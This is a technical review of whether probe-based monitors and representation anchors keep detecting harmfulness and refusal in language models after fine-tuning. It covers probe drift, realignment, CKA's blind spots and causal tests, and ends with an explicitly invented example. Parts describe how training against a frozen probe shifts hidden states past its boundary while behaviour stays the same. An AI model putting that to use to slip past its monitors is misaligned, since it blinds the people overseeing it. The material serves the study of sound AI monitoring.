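At the end of the request, the frozen harmfulness probe kept at least 97% of its separation in every model. Just before the answer, it lost most of its separation in the models with weakened refusals. Refitting the probe recovered part of the lost separation, so fine-tuning had partly moved the distinction to other directions and partly weakened it.

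The probe for request length is a control because length has nothing to do with harm. It also lost accuracy at the position just before the answer, so fine-tuning changes this position in general. But the harmfulness probe tracked refusals much more closely. Across all 138 models, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this position (rank correlation −0.87).

The same pattern appeared across requests to a single model. Cao and colleagues scaled the probe's scores so that 0 was the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 was its average for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that a model refused typically scored 0.62, and those it complied with scored 0.39. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it complied with still scored 0.95.

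The probe worked on the hidden states at the request even though they had moved. In the models with weakened refusals, these states typically moved 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and average harmless states, compared with 0.31 times in the other models. As in Tsatsos's distilled models, the movement did little damage to the separation the probe measured.

The probe's near-perfect accuracy is partly due to the data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe may partly detect differences in style. On requests from other sources, it did worse even in the original models, and after fine-tuning it separated harmful from harmless requests somewhat less well at the request position. But the contrast between the two positions remained.

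### What unanchored models imply for anchoring

These 138 models were trained without an anchor, so we can't tell from them whether an anchor would have preserved their refusals. But a frozen probe still worked at the end of the request. If a developer anchored such a model and got the same result, it would be little evidence that the anchor had helped, and it wouldn't show that the model still refused harmful requests.

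An anchor that protected only the probe's direction at the end of the request would have had almost nothing to correct in any of the 84 models with weakened refusals. An anchor on the whole hidden state at that position might have done more, because the states there did move and the model uses them to compute its answer.

The readout changed at the position just before the answer, so anchoring that position is a more obvious way to try to preserve refusals. But Cao and colleagues don't claim that this change weakened the refusals. Fine-tuning could have altered something else that caused both, in which case restoring the readout wouldn't restore the refusals. The change also began in the middle layers, between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and anchors at middle layers failed to prevent harmful answers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. That model was learning from harmful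 examples, though, and no one appears to have tested whether a middle-layer anchor preserves refusals when all the training data are harmless.

### Equal information and fixed readers

These results seem to conflict with a theorem about information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. Let X be the input and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the hidden states of two checkpoints. The condition is

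I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about X once Z₁ is known. If both quantities are zero, neither checkpoint's states add information beyond what the other's states provide about any concept Y that the input determines, such as whether a request is harmful. The best possible reader of Z₁ therefore predicts Y exactly as well as the best possible reader of Z₂.

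They also prove a version for readers of limited power, such as linear ones. It requires that a permitted map can convert each set of hidden states into the other without loss, and that combining two permitted maps gives another permitted map. They then compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. For each pair, they fitted a map from one layer's states to the other's and passed the result to the second network's remaining layers. As the similarity of the two representations approached its maximum, the chance that those remaining layers kept more than 95% of their accuracy approached 100%. They didn't test transformers or language models.

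The guarantee covers a reader fitted to the new states, or an old reader with a suitable map applied to its input, but not a frozen probe applied directly to the new states. In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, the new states contained the same information as the old ones, but only the refit probe could still separate the requests. Almudévar and Ortega state that their definition doesn't require arbitrary fixed readers to agree.

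Distance measures that ignore rotation have the same limit. The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of hidden states after the best possible rotation or reflection. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that a small Procrustes distance P implies similar outputs from the best linear readers. With both representations scaled to a standard size, the average squared difference between the outputs is at most

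(4P² − P⁴) / R

where R, which is at least 2, measures how many dimensions the difference between the representations spreads over. With R = 2 and P = 0.1, the limit is about 0.02, on a scale that goes up to 2. But the theorem fits a new reader to each representation, so it gives no guarantee for a frozen probe. It also averages over many possible concepts, and the readers for one particular concept could disagree much more.

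Penalising the squared distance from the earlier checkpoint's representations also penalises rotation, so it can limit how far a frozen probe's score moves, but only at the anchored layer.

Training changes the model's later layers in whatever way reduces the loss, so they are neither frozen nor refitted to detect the concept. The information theorem concerns what the best reader could extract, not what the model does with the information, so it allows the pattern that Cao and colleagues found.

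## When is it better to let representations move and update the reader?

Developers who want a probe to keep working can hold the model's hidden states in place, or let the states move and update the probe. The choice depends on how much anchoring the states interferes with learning and how reliably developers can update the probe afterwards.

### The cost of holding representations still

Si and Qin measured this cost in image networks trained from scratch. They split 100 classes of ImageNet photographs into 20 tasks of five classes and trained ten networks per method on the tasks in turn. One method, replay, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data but doesn't penalise change.

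With ordinary training, networks learned each new task but quickly lost the earlier ones. Replay preserved the earlier tasks best, even though the hidden states for the first task drifted further with every new one. Learning without Forgetting, which anchors the network's outputs, preserved more than ordinary training did, and its hidden states drifted at an intermediate rate. EWC with a strong penalty nearly froze the hidden states, but its networks learned later tasks poorly.

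The drift under replay left much of the geometry intact. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, although the individual vectors had changed much more. The networks still classified the old images accurately, so the information remained available to an updated probe.

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because Si and Qin did not match them for retention, new learning or how far the weights moved. A weaker EWC penalty might have given quite different results. Si and Qin therefore ran a more direct test by adding a hidden-state anchor to replay. They stored the hidden states from the last two stages for a fixed set of first-task images and penalised the squared distance from them. A stronger penalty reduced drift but also lowered accuracy on new tasks. Replay alone already preserved the first task, so the anchor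 reduced learning without improving retention and would have helped only a frozen reader.

Si and Qin note that another anchor might suppress drift while slowing learning less. LDIFS, the anchor that Mukhoti and colleagues applied to CLIP, hardly slowed learning. The reference checkpoint may explain the difference. CLIP had already been trained on a huge range of images, whereas the networks here were held close to a checkpoint trained on only five classes.

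### How drift adds up over many rounds

The cost of updating a reader depends partly on whether drift keeps growing. Let vⱼ be the change in a hidden state during round j of training. Wu expands the total squared drift after n rounds as

‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² = Σ ‖vⱼ‖² + 2 Σ vₐ · v_b

where the last sum covers every pair of rounds. Suppose each of seven rounds moves the state by a distance of 1. If all the moves point the same way, the total drift is 7. If they are all at right angles, it is √7, or about 2.6. If each move reverses the one before, it is only 1.

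Wu measured this in the 48-layer model described earlier, using seven tasks that each involved inflecting words in a different language. Besides the shared LoRA adapter and the separate, merged adapters, Wu tried training only the lookup table for short token sequences, which has 320 million rows. Each task changed only the rows looked up for its own examples.

The first three numeric columns give the relative drift from the original model on general text. The fourth is the final squared drift on mathematics divided by the sum of the squared changes in each round. This ratio would be 1 if the changes were at right angles to each other, and lower values mean that they partly cancelled. The last column gives the average drift on each earlier task's inputs, measured from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned that task.

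| What Wu trained | Mathematics, after task 1 | Mathematics, after task 7 | Code, after task 7 | Share left after cancelling | Earlier tasks' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 25% | 26% | 15% | 0.15 | 39% |
| Shared LoRA | 46% | 97% | 39% | 0.56 | 38% |
| Merged LoRA | 45% | 64% | 35% | 0.41 | 30% |

A typical round of table training moved the hidden states for mathematics by about 26% of their original length. The net change after all seven rounds was about the same, because later rounds largely undid the earlier changes. The drift affecting a frozen probe on general text would therefore have been about as large after one update as after seven.

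Unlike any penalty, the table also guarantees that hidden states stay exactly the same at every layer for inputs that read none of the rewritten rows. The output of any frozen reader on those inputs is therefore unchanged too.

But the tasks interfered with one another inside the table. Each task shared 1,277 to 4,911 rows with earlier tasks, including rows for the chat formatting that every example contains. On earlier tasks, the model's loss rose as much as with shared LoRA, and about twice as much as with merged LoRA. The model also learned the harder languages poorly with table training. Right after the Northern Sami task, it inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly, compared with 32 for shared LoRA and 31 for merged LoRA.

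Wu concludes that developers should write new knowledge only into the table and solve the interference there. This may be premature, since Wu tested only one training run per method and one task order. Table training also adjusted only about 16 million numbers per task, compared with 2.8 billion for a LoRA adapter, so some of its stability may come from how little it learned.

### Anchoring to the original or the latest checkpoint

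A developer who anchors a model through several rounds of training can keep the original checkpoint as the reference or replace it after each round. Keeping the original limits the total drift, while replacing it limits only the drift within each round. With replacement, seven rounds that each allow a drift of 1 could add up to a drift of 7.

For preserving abilities, the latest checkpoint has the advantage of containing everything the model has learned so far. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used it as the reference when they taught new image classes in stages to a model that processes images and text. Their reinforcement learning sampled several answers to each question. Even when all of these were correct, some lay much further than others from the previous checkpoint's predictions, as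 measured by KL divergence. In later tasks, rewarding only the correct answers that stayed closer than average reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those that lay further away made it considerably worse. Their final method gives each answer a bonus of up to 1, multiplied by a fixed weight, for staying close to the reference checkpoint's predictions:

bonus = exp(−α · D)

D is the current model's log-probability minus the reference checkpoint's, averaged over the tokens in the answer, with a negative average set to zero. α controls how quickly the bonus shrinks.

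These results concern abilities and outputs, not hidden states, so they don't show which reference is best for a probe. A probe fitted to the original model needs hidden states close to the original ones, but if the developer updates the probe after every round, only the latest round's change has to be small enough to correct. A moving reference encourages these small changes.

Some methods move the reference even within one round of fine-tuning. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) first fine-tunes a copy of the model normally. It then trains the original towards a series of targets, each a mixture of the current model's predictions and the fine-tuned copy's. This bounds the KL divergence of each step, but the targets move away from the starting model, so the method does little to protect a probe fitted to that model.

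### Realigning a probe without labels

As mentioned earlier, Duan got damaged probes working again without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map A that turns each new hidden state h′ into an approximation of the old one. For a linear map and a linear probe with weights w,

w · (A h′) = (Aᵀ w) · h′

Mapping the hidden states back is therefore the same as changing the probe's weights to Aᵀw. In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, A would rotate the states back, and the probe would separate the requests again.

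Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and probe. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. Those 111 included 51 of the 54 privacy probes but only 9 of the 54 refusal probes, in line with how fragile each concept had been before.

Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70. That standard is fairly lenient, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and harmfulness probes to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. The probes did much worse when Duan paired each new hidden state with the wrong old one or used a random rotation, so the repair depended on finding the right map.

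Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern in smaller models in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Probe performance fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and a linear map plus a shift restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, which matters for any method that assumes drift is mainly rotation.

Realignment can restore a probe's ranking of prompts and still leave its alarm threshold wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC, which measures ranking, changed by at most 0.0058 in every case.

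Shire and Kim then realigned the hidden states. With a general linear map, the false-alarm rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map close to a pure rotation, it missed by that much in 13 of the 27. They got better results with a simpler repair, which was to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and move the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. In the nine cases they report in most detail, this returned the false-alarm rate to its target. The repair needs no new labels, because the prompts were already known to be harmless, but it can't restore any detection ability that the probe has lost.

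Realignment may also work less well after heavier training than Duan used. Shire and Kim describe a study that carried probes through the main stages of post-training in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap to a refit probe, but it sometimes fell short of the refit probe's performance and sometimes did worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

Developers can also let a model change and then update other things that depend on its internals, such as learned prompts. *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) learns a prompt for each task and does not constrain how the model changes afterwards. After each update, it adjusts the old prompts until the new model's predictions match those the old model made with the original prompts.

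### Training against a fixed probe

A fixed reader becomes even less reliable when training optimizes directly against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the main training signal to make models less harmful. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored their hidden states for harmfulness, and training lowered those scores. A KL penalty kept the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to those of the original model.

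With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero, but the answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction, which left both on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. For example, suppose harmful answers originally score 2 and harmless ones −2, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 3, they become −1 and −5. The probe now flags neither group, although a threshold of −3 would separate them perfectly. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, which is further evidence that an output anchor can fail to keep a frozen probe accurate.

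The model's answers became much less harmful when the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step. They continued fitting it to the current model's hidden states, using the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts with their original labels. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over the course of training. In a separate experiment on honesty with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, updated linear probes raised the model's score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63. General abilities stayed close to the original level in both experiments.

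New probes could also detect harmfulness about as well after the models were trained against an updated linear probe. Their AUC was 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before that training.

However, the less harmful models hardly ever refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Training on the probe's score pushed the models away from one direction without showing them examples of good answers.

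Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimise for moving hidden states across a probe's boundary, so this experiment provides little evidence about how quickly a monitor goes out of date in normal use. It does show that a fixed probe's score can improve while the behaviour the probe was meant to track stays the same.

Dingeto trained the readers and the model together for a different purpose, to keep chosen content readable. The training loss is

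L = L_language + w · L_readers

where L_readers is the error of linear readers that predict facts about the text from the hidden states. This penalises the model for making the content unreadable but lets the hidden states move anywhere else. Dingeto continued the pretraining of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and chose 64 words that its hidden states should keep track of. New probes then detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra loss. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.010, which could be chance.

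The readers could achieve a low loss without detecting any words. With 512 words, one version did this by always answering that a word was absent, and new probes could not detect the words either. Weighting the rare positive examples more heavily fixed this.

### Coordinates that move with the model

Another option is to describe each hidden state by its relation to other examples instead of by its raw numbers. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, build on an idea that Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. They choose a fixed set of k landmark examples, a₁ to a_k, and replace the hidden state h(x) with its angles to theirs:

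r(x) = (angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(a_k))

Bakker and Louizos call these landmarks "anchors", but the method adds no penalty to training. After an update, the developer runs the landmarks through the new model and recomputes the angles. The probe takes r(x) as input and does not change.

Suppose two landmarks have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input has hidden state (0.6, 0.8). The input's coordinates are its angles to the two landmarks, 53 and 37 degrees. If an update rotates all three states together or doubles their length, the coordinates stay the same. But if the update adds the same vector to all three, the angles generally change.

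The method can even transfer a probe between models that different companies trained separately. Bakker and Louizos joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles. When tested on detecting unsafe answers, probes averaged an AUC of 0.949 on the model they came from and 0.864 on other models. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' hidden states have the same number of dimensions.

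There is less evidence on updates to a single model. After two Qwen models were fine-tuned on refusals, probes that used angles across all layers held up better than ordinary probes. They also held up better than probes that used angles at a single layer, so combining layers may explain part of the advantage. The test used XSTest, the same prompts as Duan's refusal probe. That probe was the most stable of the four, so privacy would have been a harder test.

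Angles to the landmarks can also lose a distinction that the new model still represents. Bakker and Louizos took a probe trained on another model to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct. When they transferred it to GPT-OSS-20B, its AUC was 0.524, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the model still represented whether its solution would be correct, but not in the same relation to the landmarks.

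### What each route assumes

All these methods need something to stay constant between the two checkpoints, but they differ in what it is.

| Route | What the developer needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor the hidden states | Control over training, and anchor inputs that cover the concept | The concept appears in inputs unlike the anchor inputs, or new tasks require the states to move |
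| Realign the frozen probe | Both checkpoints and the same unlabelled prompts | The distinction has weakened, or no simple map reverses the drift |
| Refit the probe | Labelled examples for the new model | The old labels are no longer correct |
| Use angles to landmarks | The same landmarks in both models | The angles between examples have changed |

Poorly chosen anchor inputs can leave a frozen reader unprotected, as happened with the classifier for car models in the CLIP experiment, and correcting them means repeating the training. Realignment also needs representative prompts, but a developer who discovers a gap can add prompts and refit the map in minutes.

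Whether old labels are still right depends on what they describe. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so a harmfulness probe can reuse its labels indefinitely. A probe that predicts whether the model will refuse needs new labels once fine-tuning has changed which requests it refuses. Labels for lying are even harder to keep correct because they depend on what the model believes. A model that calls a true medical claim false is mistaken if it believes the claim is false, but the same answer is a lie if the model has since learned that the claim is true.

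Realignment avoids collecting new labels, but the reader keeps the meaning it learned from the old model. A realigned refusal probe could accurately predict whether the old model would have refused, which may no longer match what the new model does.

Updating the reader is usually better when there are only a few probes and their labels describe the text itself. It takes little compute and doesn't restrict learning, and a developer can do it after someone else has changed the model. The case for anchoring is stronger with a sparse autoencoder, because training a new one produces thousands of features that someone has to label or match to the old ones. It is strongest when a concept would otherwise fade, because no new reader could then recover it. Features faded this way in the image classifier of Masip and colleagues.

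## How can one test whether an anchored concept still means the same thing?

A concept keeps its meaning through further training if the same inputs still activate it and it still has the same effect on the model's behaviour. A probe can test only whether the same inputs activate it. To test its effect, a developer has to change the concept's representation inside the model and see how the behaviour changes.

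The anchor loss is weak evidence of either, because training minimised it on the anchor inputs. A developer can learn more by computing the same distance on new inputs. If drift is 2% on the anchor inputs and 20% on similar requests outside that set, the model has mostly learned to match the reference checkpoint on particular prompts.

Quantities that the loss doesn't measure can also change while the loss stays low. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trained a model's early layers to imitate steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states, in this case to make reasoning more efficient. When the loss measured only how far the hidden state lay along that vector, training distorted the other dimensions, and the model rambled and repeated itself. The imitation worked when the layers were trained to match the whole hidden state.

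### What CKA leaves out

Researchers often use CKA to check whether two checkpoints represent inputs alike. Let X hold the reference checkpoint's hidden states, with one row per input, and let Y hold the later checkpoint's. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If an anchor reduces the squared distance to zero, Y equals X and CKA is 1. On the anchor inputs, a high CKA therefore adds little to what the loss already showed.

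For example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is 10 for long texts and −10 for short ones, the second is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and the third is always 0. A frozen probe reads the second number. With four inputs that cover every combination, three possible changes have these effects:

| Change | CKA | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| The second number becomes 0 for every text | 0.99995 | Can't separate the texts |
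| The second number changes sign | 1 | Gets every text wrong |
| The third number becomes 100 for harmful texts | 0.05 | Still works perfectly |

Erasing harmfulness hardly changes CKA because text length accounts for nearly all the variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, shows that CKA weights directions by how much variance they explain. In tests reported in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten directions with the most variance. A safety concept that few texts activate could easily lie outside those ten directions.

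Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, produced the opposite error in a real image network, where CKA was low even though the reader still worked. They took the network's last-layer representations of 10,000 photographs and shifted those of one class in a direction that didn't cross a linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to almost 0, but the same classifier sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy.

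They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers while matching its original outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they pushed all the scores up and 85.4% after they pushed them all down. CKA can also be high without manipulation. The early layers of a properly trained network scored as fairly similar to those of a network trained on random labels and those of an untrained network, although linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

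The choice of inputs also affects the score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, an entry in a 2026 challenge on comparing representations, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs. The accompanying report, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, writes the representations as X = M + W, where M contains the average for each input's category and W the deviations from it. If the categories lie far apart, M dominates the score. On pictures of only dogs and wild relatives such as wolves, CKA averaged 0.446 across about 141 image models. That figure partly reflects a search for the images on which the models disagreed most.

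For the same reason, two checkpoints that both separate harmful from harmless requests can have a high CKA even if they arrange the harmful requests quite differently. Computing CKA on harmful requests alone would reveal this. Developers should also use the debiased version of CKA, because hidden states often have more dimensions than there are test inputs. In brain recordings, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that after shuffling destroyed the real correspondence, ordinary CKA still gave similar values, while the debiased score was close to zero.

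Even with better inputs and debiasing, a similarity score doesn't show whether the model uses the information it represents. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) removed groups of units from networks and found that every similarity score they tested tracked the loss of linearly decodable information better than the loss of network performance. This fits the theory of Harvey and colleagues, who show that CKA measures how well the best linear decoders of two representations agree.

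In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained digit classifiers with an extra loss that made individual neurons specialise in single digits. The average CKA between these classifiers and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks, and their accuracy was about the same. But the specialised classifiers used more specialised pathways and did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits (28.2% compared with 31.8%).

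### Removing or amplifying a direction

A causal test changes the concept's direction d, scaled to length one, in both checkpoints and compares the effects on behaviour. Removing the direction replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · d) d

and amplifying it with strength a gives

h′ = h + a ‖h‖ d

If removing d makes the reference checkpoint stop refusing harmful requests but hardly affects the later one, the direction has lost its role.

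Removing any direction does some damage, so the test needs a random direction for comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran this control on two halves of its data. Removing a random direction reduced the number of responses showing the behaviour from 21 to 19 out of 50 in one half and left it at 23 in the other.

Finding no effect can still be misleading, because later layers may restore what the experimenter removed. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer changed the hidden state there, but the change faded within a few layers and didn't affect behaviour. Steering at a range of layers made the change last through to the output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction at all 80 layers for this reason.

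The model may also represent the concept along several directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a hidden state (y, y), which contains y twice. Removing the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. If the model also reads the second copy, its behaviour won't change, even though that behaviour depends on y.

In every case Jiang checked in his small sequence models, removing a probe's direction and refitting the probe restored its original accuracy. He therefore removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, deleting all these directions reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

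The best direction for reading a concept may also be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The directions ranged from the plain difference between the two classes' average hidden states to versions increasingly corrected for variation within each class. Moderate correction gave the best probes, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering worked best with less correction. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's effect on the model's answers.

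A frozen probe's direction may therefore have had little causal effect even before further training, so its effect in the reference checkpoint is an essential baseline. A developer can also choose a probe that reads directions the model uses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large influence on later computation. This lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and made them much better at steering the model. Such a probe would also be a better target for an anchor.

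Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same KL divergence. Comparisons between checkpoints need the same precaution, because otherwise a checkpoint that has become more sensitive to disturbances in general would seem to rely more on the concept.

### When a feature keeps its place but changes its role

*Crosscoding Through Time* turns such comparisons into a score for the features of a crosscoder, the shared dictionary for several checkpoints described earlier. In its grammar tests, a sentence has one correct next word and one wrong one, such as "are" and "is" after a plural subject. The model's error on a sentence x is

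m(x) = log p(wrong word | x) − log p(correct word | x)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the experimenter sets the feature to zero. A positive IE means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct word. For checkpoints 1 and 2, the Relative Indirect Effect is

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A score of 0 means the feature matters only in checkpoint 1, a score of 1 means it matters only in checkpoint 2, and a score of 0.5 means its effect is equally large in both. With three checkpoints, each is scored by its share of the total effect.

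The paper applied this to Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it gradually lost importance. A feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it became important only after 4 billion tokens. A feature for "man" had 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so its role would have seemed stable if only the first and last checkpoints were compared.

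The paper estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, and it warns that such estimates don't strictly guarantee causation. The formula also discards the sign of each effect, so a feature that supports the correct word in one checkpoint and opposes it equally strongly in the other scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose role hasn't changed.

Such a reversal can happen in practice. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared a general chat model with a security-trained model built on the same base model. Both classified computer scripts as malicious or benign through largely the same internal route, but removing one kind of cue lowered the general model's "malicious" score by 1.60 on average and raised the security model's by 1.13. Applying the RelIE formula to these numbers gives 0.41, which looks like a nearly unchanged role, so developers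 should report the two signed effects as well as the ratio.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show how to find where in a model such a change arose. They studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The attention heads responsible already existed in the base models, and copying the base model's weights for these heads into a chat model barely changed its behaviour. In two model families, the final reinforcement learning stage made the suggestions more influential. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage, the effect of a suggestion moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping them in random sets of six layers that excluded the layers already known to matter moved it less than 30% of the way.

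A developer could test whether a change in behaviour arose before or after an anchored layer by copying the reference checkpoint's hidden states into the trained model at that layer. Suppose the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. If copying the hidden states restores the refusals, the change arose before that layer. If it doesn't, the later layers must have changed.

### A sequence of tests

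These methods suggest five steps, all on inputs that the anchor didn't cover:

1. Apply the frozen probe, and check its false-alarm rate at the original threshold as well as its AUC.
2. Refit the probe on the later checkpoint.
3. Measure the angle between the concept's old and new directions.
4. Remove and amplify the direction in both checkpoints, with random directions as a control.
5. Compare the behaviour that the concept is supposed to influence.

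The angle needs a baseline, because two samples of data give different directions even when the model hasn't changed. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted directions to two halves of its data and compared them. Directions computed as the difference between class averages had a cosine of 0.82 between the halves, or an angle of 35 degrees, while directions from a regularised classifier had a cosine of only 0.29, or 73 degrees. The difference between class averages is therefore safer with small samples. With either method, the angle shows that the concept has moved only if it is clearly larger than that method's baseline.

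Developers should also run the tests on a model trained on the same data without an anchor, because a frozen probe may keep working without one, as it did in the models that Cao and colleagues tested.

The table gives the most likely meaning of some combinations of results. The causal effect is that of the old direction.

| Frozen probe | Refit probe | Angle | Causal effect | Behaviour | Likely meaning |
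|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Small | Same | Same | The concept has kept its role on the inputs tested |
| Works | Works | Small | Gone | Changed | The geometry has survived, but the model no longer uses this direction |
| Works | Works | Small | Gone | Same | The model now produces the behaviour in another way |
| Works | Works | Small | Reversed | Same on ordinary tests | The model treats the concept as evidence for the opposite conclusion |
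| Works | Works | Small | Same | Changed | Something else has changed, such as how much evidence the model needs before it refuses |
| Ranks well, but too many false alarms | Works | Small | Same | Same | All scores have shifted, and the threshold needs resetting |
| Fails | Works | Large | Weak, but strong along the new direction | Same | The concept has moved, and the reader needs updating |
| Fails | Fails | Unclear | Gone | Changed | The model has lost the concept or encodes it in a form that linear probes can't read |

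### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions and anchors the hidden states at layer 15 on 500 prompts, because a harmfulness probe reads that layer. It also trains a copy without the anchor, then tests the original model and both fine-tuned models on new requests. For the causal test, it removes each model's own harmfulness direction from layer 15 onward.

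| Measurement | Reference checkpoint | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on the anchor inputs | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Drift on new requests | 0% | 39% | 9% |
| CKA on new requests | 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AUC of the frozen probe | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| AUC of a refit probe | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Angle from the old direction | 9° (between two samples) | 48° | 11° |
| Harmful requests refused | 94% | 60% | 61% |
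| Refused after removing the direction | 30% | 55% | 57% |
| Refused after removing a random direction | 93% | 59% | 60% |

The anchor kept the frozen probe accurate, and the angle of 11 degrees is hardly larger than the baseline. But the anchored model's refusal rate on harmful requests is within one point of the unanchored copy's. Removing the direction eliminates 68% of the reference checkpoint's refusals but only 7% of the anchored model's. The concept can still be read from its old direction, but it has lost most of its influence on refusals.

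The anchored model might still use information about harmfulness encoded in other directions. To check, the company removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe can detect harmfulness. Refusals fall to 55%, compared with 59% when it removes the same number of random directions, so most of the remaining refusals probably depend on something else, such as particular alarming words.

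Finally, the company copies the reference checkpoint's layer-15 hidden states into the anchored model at every token of the request. The refusal rate rises only from 61% to 63%, so even perfect anchoring at layer 15 would have restored almost none of the lost refusals, because the change is in the layers above it.
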